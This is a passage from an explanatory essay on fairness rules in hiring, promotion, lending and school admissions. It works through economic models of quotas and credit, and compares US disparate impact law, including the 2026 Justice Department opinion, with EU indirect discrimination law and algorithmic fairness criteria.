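In the good case, employers promote B's workers when their results are unclear. Training becomes worthwhile, B catches up with A, and employers would keep promoting equal shares of both groups even if the government abolished the quota. In the bad case, employers continue to think that few of B's workers are trained, so they meet the quota by promoting workers from B who clearly failed. Untrained workers in B then have an 80% chance of promotion, so few of B's workers train, and the employers' low opinion is correct. Promotion rates are equal, but the gap in skills is wider than before the quota.

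Coate and Loury think both outcomes are plausible, but their model does not determine which will occur. They suggest that rewarding workers directly for their advancement is more reliable than forcing employers to promote them. In the illustration, a $3,000 bonus for each promoted worker from B would make training worth $5,200 even under the employers' harsh standard. Then 52% would train, the share of trained workers among those from B with unclear results would rise to 76%, and employers would start to promote them. The government could then stop paying the bonus.

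A minimum standard would also prevent the bad outcome. If the law let employers refuse anybody who clearly failed the test, an untrained worker from B would have at most a 20% chance of promotion, and training would be worthwhile. The danger therefore comes mainly from rigid quotas when employers think the applicant pool is weak. Norway's boards do not seem to fit this pattern, since the quota brought in women who were better qualified than their predecessors.

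### Loans that harm the borrowers

A fairness rule can also do harm when the good it distributes is risky, such as a loan to someone who cannot repay it. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) studied whether demographic parity and equal true positive rates leave a disadvantaged group better off after one round of lending.

In their simulation, a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after default. If someone's chance of repaying is p, the expected change is

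75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150.

A borrower gains from a loan on average only if p, the chance of repaying, is above two-thirds. A bank is usually more cautious, since it earns only the interest on a good loan but can lose the whole sum on a bad one. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, it lends only to people with at least an 80% chance of repaying. People with a chance between 67% and 80% would therefore gain from a loan on average but do not get one. A fairness rule that makes the bank lend to them helps their group, but it begins to hurt the group if it extends lending to people below 67%.

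If the 600 jobs in the hiring example are again treated as loans, high scorers from B have a 57% chance of repaying, so each loan to them lowers the borrower's score by about 21 points on average. The original policy makes 100 of these loans, which lowers B's average score by about two points, while demographic parity makes 300, which lowers it by about six. If a default lowered a score only as much as a repayment raised it, the same loans would raise B's average, and demographic parity would raise it more.

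Liu and colleagues proved that demographic parity and equal true positive rates can each raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, and that neither criterion is always better than the other. Under mild assumptions, a bank that maximises profit never lowers the average, because it is more cautious than it needs to be to protect borrowers' scores. Demographic parity never gives the disadvantaged group fewer loans than profit maximisation does, so the risk is that the bank lends too much. Equalising true positive rates can lead to too much lending or too little. Suppose that a fifth of the disadvantaged group are almost certain to repay and the rest are almost certain to default, while many people in the other group fall somewhere in between. A profit-maximising bank may then already lend to 83% of the good borrowers in the disadvantaged group and only 51% of those in the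 other. To equalise these rates, it might cut its lending to the disadvantaged group.

Liu and colleagues also ran the simulation on the credit-score data for Black and white borrowers from Hardt and colleagues' study. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered Black borrowers' average score, while equal true positive rates did not. Neither criterion lowered it when a default cost ten times as much, because the bank lent less to everyone and could match the two groups' rates without lending to people who were likely to default.

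If the bank underestimates how often a group repays, both criteria become safer, because some of the people it wrongly considers risky would benefit from a loan. This is another reason to find out whether a measured gap is real before choosing a rule. Liu and colleagues suggest that a lender who wants to help a group could drop both criteria and maximise the group's expected improvement, subject to a limit on lost profit. That aim is sensible, but it requires knowing how loans affect people. The simulation assumes the figures of 75 and 150 points and assumes that rejection has no average effect, and it covers only one round. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) offers a training method that does not need a formula for the later effects, but somebody still has to measure them, for example by recording how much borrowers save.

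### A temporary quota for first jobs

If a quota ends the conditions that made it necessary, it should be possible to remove it later. Hu and Chen (2017) designed a quota with this aim in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*. Their model has an entry-level market, where people get their first skilled job, and a permanent market, where they spend the rest of their careers. Firms must hire equal shares of each group in the entry-level market. In the permanent market, they can hire anyone, based on each worker's record of good and bad results.

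The two groups have the same spread of ability, but one has a worse reputation, meaning that fewer of its members have produced good results recently. This makes education harder to get for the group's next generation, for example because they have less access to resources. If firms hire without regard to group, fewer members of that group get the education that firms look for, so its reputation stays low. The gap can last forever even though no firm is prejudiced.

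The entry quota interrupts this process. Firms set a lower educational requirement for the group with higher costs, so they reach equally able people in both groups. As more of that group's members do well, its reputation rises and education becomes cheaper for those who follow. The two requirements converge until firms would hire equal shares of both groups without the quota, which then has no effect. Hu and Chen also prove that, when firms' demand for skilled workers is unsaturated, the final state with the quota leaves some people better off and nobody worse off than the final state without it. This result compares only the final states, so it doesn't account for applicants from the favoured group who lose a place during the transition.

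The quota works in Hu and Chen's model but can fail in Coate and Loury's because the incentives differ. In Hu and Chen's model, firms can see how much education an applicant has, so nobody gets a first job without investing in education. Workers hired under the quota then have to perform well to keep a skilled job, because the permanent market has no quota. When the quota fails in Coate and Loury's model, untrained workers get promoted and the model ends there. Hu and Chen's result also depends on the assumption that success by some members of a group makes it easier for later members to get an education. The Norwegian findings suggest that this may not happen, though a quota on a few hundred boards is a much smaller intervention than a quota on all first jobs.

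Laboratory evidence suggests that temporary measures often end too soon. In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018) had participants play firms and workers in a simple labour market where firms came to discriminate against one group. Subsidies for hiring that group's members practically eliminated the discrimination, regardless of the size of the subsidy. The discrimination mostly returned after the subsidies stopped, although longer subsidies had somewhat longer-lasting effects. Firms had been slow to change their beliefs about the workers, much as villagers in West Bengal needed a second woman leader before they judged women and men alike.

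## How discrimination law divides the two principles

American discrimination law has one rule about how decision-makers treat people and another about the results of their decisions. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute such as race or sex. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral rule that burdens one group more than others without a good enough reason. The ban on disparate treatment is close to formal equality of opportunity. A disparate impact claim starts with unequal outcomes, and critics of the ban say it demands equal ones. But an employer can defend unequal results by showing that the rule that produced them is necessary for the job.

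### Griggs v. Duke Power

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 applies both rules to employers. Duke Power, a North Carolina electricity company, had employed Black workers only in its lowest-paid department. On the day Title VII took effect in 1965, the company began requiring new employees in every other department to pass two aptitude tests, in addition to having the high-school diploma it already required. In 1960, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men.

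In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power because neither its diploma requirement nor its aptitude tests were significantly related to doing the jobs well. White employees hired before the company required diplomas were still performing satisfactorily. The Court ruled this way even though a trial court had found that the company had not intended to discriminate. It did not tell the company to hire equal shares of Black and white workers, and the company could have kept a requirement that predicted good work.

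In 1991 Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII. A claim now has three steps, which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel sets out in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026):

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job related and "consistent with business necessity".
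3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines' rule of thumb for the first step, the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of disparate impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. They may not do so if very few people applied, and they can also count a smaller gap if it is statistically and practically significant.

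The table applies the rule to the employer with 600 jobs and 1,000 applicants from each group.

| Policy | Selection rates, A and B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate use of score and group | 50%, 10% | 0.20 |
| Most accurate use of score and postcode | 47%, 13% | 0.29 |
| Perfect test, places drawn by lot among the qualified | 40%, 20% | 0.50 |
| Existing test, places drawn by lot among high scorers | 35%, 25% | 0.70 |
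| Demographic parity | 30%, 30% | 1.00 |

The blind draw among high scorers fails the four-fifths rule, and a perfect test fails it by a wider margin. The ratio therefore does not show whether a test is good or bad, so a disparate impact claim has two more steps.

At the second step, the employer can defend the blind draw by pointing out that 71% of high scorers are qualified, compared with 13% of low scorers. An applicant from B would then have to find an equally effective practice with a smaller gap, such as a test that identifies more of B's qualified people. If no such practice exists, the employer wins and B still gets only 247 jobs.

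The postcode policy is harder to judge because postcodes are a proxy for group membership. Applicants could propose using the test alone, and the employer would reply that this finds 25 fewer qualified people. The legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst warned in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that a data-mining model may pass the business-necessity test simply because it predicts well, since such models are built to find correlations.

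The most accurate policy, which gives group A 500 of the jobs, is unlawful if the groups are races. It treats people with the same score differently because of their race, and business necessity is no defence to intentional discrimination. American law therefore bars an employer from using race as evidence about a person, however good the evidence. It also bars the restaurant owner with prejudiced customers from hiring to suit their racial preferences, which the Office of Legal Counsel notes is itself intentional discrimination.

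### Ricci v. DeStefano

An employer that tries to avoid disparate impact can commit disparate treatment. In 2003, New Haven, Connecticut, tested firefighters for promotion to lieutenant and captain. Black candidates passed at about half the rate of white candidates, and none scored high enough for the vacant posts. The city feared a disparate impact claim, so it threw out the results and promoted nobody. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

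In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the firefighters who sued New Haven. It held that the city had rejected the exam results because of the race of the people who did well. To justify that, the city needed "a strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The pass rates violated the four-fifths rule, but this met only the first of the three steps in proving disparate impact. The city had no strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that it had refused an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative.

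The Court allowed employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. A developer who compares draft models before anyone applies is in a better position than New Haven, because no candidate has yet earned a result that the developer could take away.

Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the ruling but thought it had only postponed the harder question of whether the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection allows disparate impact liability.

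### From the admissions ruling to the 2026 opinion

In 2023 the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. One of its reasons was that when places are limited, favoring applicants of one race disadvantages the others. Applicants may still describe how race has affected their lives. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues imagine a college that sets a lower threshold for Black applicants, which the ruling would now prohibit.

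That ruling concerned disparate treatment, but in April 2025 President Donald Trump addressed disparate impact in Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy". JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026) reports that the order told the EEOC and other agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact claims. In a later press release, the Justice Department quoted the order's claim that the doctrine creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. This is an exaggeration, since New Haven's exams had very different outcomes by race and the Court still found no strong case against them.

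On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group.
2. Employers who fear liability will therefore adjust their decisions by race.
3. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race or to pressure others into doing so.
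4. So disparate impact liability is constitutional only as a means of detecting practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination.

To keep liability within that limit, the office would change how courts and agencies interpret each of the three steps. An applicant would have to prove that the practice itself caused the gap. An employer would need to show only that its practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose. An alternative practice would have to be just as effective and no more costly or burdensome.

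The first premise is probably true. The law professor Gail Heriot (2020), in *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal*, argues that it is hard to think of a qualification employers have actually used that does not exclude more of one group than another. But this shows only that the first step is easy to pass. An employer with a good test can still win at the second.

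The second premise has some force because successfully defending a test can be expensive. Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer may have to document up to 34 "essential" items about a single validation study. The employer in the hiring example could instead move 20 jobs from A to B, which would raise the ratio to four-fifths and lose only about five qualified hires. Some employers must have been tempted to make this kind of change. However, moving jobs by race is disparate treatment, and New Haven, the office's main example, lost in court for doing something similar.

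The opinion is weakest in its reading of business necessity. The office lists aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements among the practices that courts should presume to be job related, yet the Supreme Court rejected both requirements in *Griggs*. The office answers that Duke Power had segregated its jobs and introduced the tests on the day Title VII took effect, so intentional discrimination was a serious possibility. That history is accurate, but the Court held that a lack of discriminatory intent did not make the requirements lawful.

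The causation requirement matters most when a gap originates outside the firm. If worse schools explain why fewer of B's applicants are qualified, the employer can argue that the schools caused the gap and its test only measured it. In *Griggs*, however, the Court treated inferior segregated schooling as a reason to examine the tests more closely. This legal disagreement is close to the philosophical one about whether an employer has any responsibility for injustices that happened before people applied.

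A recent precedent also supports the office's position. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Supreme Court limited a ban on discriminatory results in voting law to cases where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The Court may read Title VII the same way, though it has not yet done so.

### What the opinion does not change

The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson published a reply in November 2026. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), they argue that Title VII does not require racial proportionality and that the office has no evidence that disparate impact forces employers to discriminate. They add that the office's opinions do not bind anyone outside the executive branch.

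The opinion does not change Title VII's text, and applicants can still bring their own disparate impact claims, as the National Law Review points out in *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Statistics can still help prove intentional discrimination. The office also expressly declined to address age discrimination, which a different statute covers. That exception matters for software because in May 2025 a federal judge in California let applicants over 40 join together in a disparate impact claim against Workday, whose programs screen candidates for many employers.

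State law also remains in force, and some states are moving in the opposite direction from the federal government. New York has amended its human rights law to confirm that a neutral employment practice can be unlawful because of its effects, without proof of motive. In September 2026, 14 state attorneys general issued *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, which tells residents and employers that disparate impact liability remains legal and enforceable. It also explains that the needs of a particular business may justify a disparate effect in hiring. The federal government may argue that federal law overrides such state rules, since the 2025 order told the Attorney General to examine that question.

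The EEOC has been removing its own guidance. It rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Ogletree. In October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). It has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. That was the latest reported step, in October, and the proposal does not itself end the Guidelines.

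Even a completed withdrawal would not repeal disparate impact. The EEOC accepts that it can make binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting, so the four-fifths rule was only ever guidance to courts. The practical loss could still be large, because a rejected applicant sees only one decision, while a federal agency can demand records of how the program treated everyone else. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the commission, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that until Congress passes new laws, traditional civil rights law is one of the few ways to hold anyone accountable when a hiring program rejects people for reasons unrelated to the job.

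### The Montgomery County case

The Supreme Court will soon consider what counts as harm to a group. Montgomery County, Maryland, has four selective "magnet" programmes for able middle-school pupils, and since the pandemic it has chosen among qualifying pupils by lottery. Pupils qualify partly by test scores, which the county compares only with those of pupils at schools with similar levels of poverty. The parents who are suing put the threshold for entering the lottery at the 85th percentile on this local scale. In the Association for Education Fairness' *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), they calculate that for the science programmes, a pupil at the most affluent schools must reach the 93rd percentile of the whole district in mathematics, while a pupil at the poorest needs only the 60th.

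This is Roemer's idea of ranking people within their type, with school poverty as the circumstance. The Montgomery County Board of Education's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) describes the lottery as race-neutral and race-blind. Once pupils are in the lottery, their scores no longer affect their chances. The board also promises advanced teaching at local schools to able pupils who do not win a magnet place.

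The parents, who are Asian American, argue that the county chose its rules to reduce the number of Asian American pupils, many of whom attend affluent schools. An earlier version of the rules also used local comparisons, and under it the Asian American share of invitations to one science programme fell from 45.6% to 31.5%. The parents report that the lottery produced even lower numbers of Asian American pupils in the science programmes.

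The parents' claim rests on the Constitution, which forbids only intentional discrimination, so the effect on Asian American pupils matters as evidence of intent. The lower courts dismissed the case because those pupils still won a larger share of places than their share of applicants. On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to decide, in *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026), whether plaintiffs must show that their group's share of places was smaller than its share of applicants.

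Neither baseline is reliable, as the hiring example shows. If the employer switches from its original policy to the blind draw, A's share of the jobs falls from 83% to 59%. This is a large loss compared with the past, but the old policy favoured A unfairly, so A's old share is a poor measure of what it is owed. If the employer then replaces the blind draw with 300 jobs for each group, purely to achieve racial balance, A's share falls to 50%, the same as its share of applicants. The applicant-pool baseline therefore shows no harm, although the employer acted because of race and 42 qualified people from A lost their jobs as a result.

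The parents, quoted in ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026), make this second point when they argue that a government could set racial targets, hit them and escape any inquiry into its motives. They seem right that a group's share of applicants should not be a precondition for looking at other evidence. But they could win on this question and still lose the case, because the trial court also found that they had not plausibly alleged a racial motive for the lottery. The county introduced the lottery because it could not safely hold its usual exam during the pandemic.

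### Indirect discrimination in EU law

European Union law distinguishes *direct discrimination*, which resembles disparate treatment, from *indirect discrimination*, which resembles disparate impact. A neutral rule is indirectly discriminatory if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Intent is irrelevant, and EU law has no fixed counterpart to the four-fifths rule. In a 1999 case about a British employment rule that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women could satisfy, the EU's Court of Justice said the gap did not appear large enough, but added that a smaller gap might count if it persisted for years.

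The necessity standard is stricter than the one the Office of Legal Counsel prefers. In 1986 the Court of Justice considered a case against Bilka, a German department store whose pension scheme disadvantaged part-time staff, most of them women. The store could keep the scheme only if it was necessary to meet a real business need. Under this approach the employer with 600 jobs could probably still defend an accurate test, but it would have more trouble defending the use of postcodes that only stand in for group membership.

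EU law also rejects the argument that accuracy excuses direct discrimination. Insurers used to charge men and women different premiums based on sound statistics. In 2011 the Court of Justice struck down the exemption that allowed this.

### Kalanke and Marschall

EU law permits *positive action*, meaning measures that help an under-represented group, but the Court of Justice has limited it using a distinction close to the one between equality of opportunity and equality of outcome. A law in the German city-state of Bremen gave women priority over equally qualified men wherever women held fewer than half of the posts at that level. Eckhard Kalanke lost a promotion in the parks department because of this law. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court ruled that automatic priority went too far. The directive then in force allowed measures to promote equal opportunity, but the Court reasoned that Bremen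 had replaced equal opportunity with the result it was supposed to produce.

In *Marschall* (1997), the Court accepted a very similar rule from North Rhine-Westphalia, which differed by allowing an equally qualified man to be chosen if reasons specific to him favored him. The Court also reasoned that equal qualifications do not guarantee equal chances, since employers may pass over women because of stereotypes about their careers and family duties. In a Swedish case in 2000, it rejected a rule that preferred a sufficiently qualified woman to a better-qualified man.

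The saving clause in *Marschall* is hard to apply in software. A program that automatically breaks every tie in favour of women follows the same rule Bremen used. To comply with *Marschall*, someone would have to consider each pair of tied candidates as individuals, including facts the program never recorded. The tie-break in the 2022 directive on company boards also allows exceptions.

### Criteria that preserve bias

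In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue that many popular fairness criteria fit EU law badly. They call a criterion *bias preserving* if a program that reproduced the existing labels perfectly would always satisfy it. Equal true positive rates and equalized odds are bias preserving. Demographic parity is *bias transforming*, because a program that reproduced the labels perfectly could still violate it.

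Hardt and colleagues considered it an advantage that a perfect predictor always meets their criteria. Wachter and colleagues see this as the problem, because the labels may record the effects of discrimination. If managers failed to recognise half of the good workers in group B, a program can meet equalized odds by repeating the managers' mistakes. Wachter and colleagues read EU law as aiming at substantive equality, which requires removing inherited disadvantage as well as treating people alike. They conclude that anyone who uses a bias-preserving criterion where such disadvantage exists should have to justify the choice.

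In related work, they recommend comparing a group's share of the people accepted with its share of those rejected. Under the blind draw, B makes up 41% of the people hired and 54% of those rejected, which calls for an explanation. They also allow the comparison to be limited to people who match on a permitted factor. Among high scorers, B makes up 41% of both the hired and the rejected, so the disparity disappears. This second comparison is valid only if the test score is a legitimate factor, which a court would have to decide.

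Their argument is persuasive as a reason to require justification, but it would be less persuasive as a reason for a ban, because some labels are accurate, some gaps are nobody's fault, and EU law itself allows employers to justify indirect discrimination. An engineer also can't learn from a bias-transforming criterion how to close the gap lawfully. An employer that used group thresholds to give group B 300 jobs would prefer some people who are less likely to be qualified, which the Court of Justice rejected in the Swedish case.

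### What a designer may do with group thresholds

In 1991 the US Congress explicitly barred employers from adjusting scores on an employment test, or using different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This outlawed a practice the US Employment Service had used in the 1980s, when it ranked people on an aptitude test within their own racial group before referring them to employers. A program's score probably counts as a test, in which case the ban appears to cover both group-specific thresholds and the "repair" technique. Courts have left some room for physical differences between the sexes. In 2016 a federal appeals court accepted that the FBI could require 30 push-ups from male trainees and 14 from female ones.

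| What the designer does | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Uses race to make hiring predictions more accurate | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Sets a lower hiring cut-off for a disadvantaged group | Banned for employment tests | Unlawful if less qualified people win automatically |
| Breaks ties in favour of an under-represented sex | Legally risky | Allowed with individual assessment |
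| Uses one cut-off that leaves a gap | Lawful if job related, unless an equally effective alternative has less impact | Lawful if appropriate and necessary |

American employers once had more freedom to run voluntary affirmative action programmes. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court let Kaiser Aluminum reserve half of the places in a training scheme for Black workers until their share of skilled jobs matched their share of the local workforce. The Court has never overruled that decision, but the Office of Legal Counsel thinks later rulings may have destroyed its legal basis. An employer who relied on it today would be taking a considerable risk.

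Designers can often reduce a gap without setting group thresholds, because several models may predict equally well and still select different people. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Emily Black, Pauline Kim and colleagues argue that companies should have to search for the model with the least disparate impact before they use one. One rule that ignores group membership would apply to every applicant, and the employer would lose no accuracy. Such a search fits the third step of an American disparate impact claim, and it would help a company show that its model is necessary under EU law.

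Under the 2026 opinion, even this search is open to challenge in the United States. The Office of Legal Counsel regards a neutral measure as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. A developer who picks the fairer of two equally accurate models might therefore be accused of intentional discrimination, while one who refuses to search might lose a disparate impact claim. The first developer has a good defence in *Ricci*, which allows for designing a fair test in advance, particularly if the developer is looking for irrelevant features that exclude qualified people and not aiming at a fixed share for each race.
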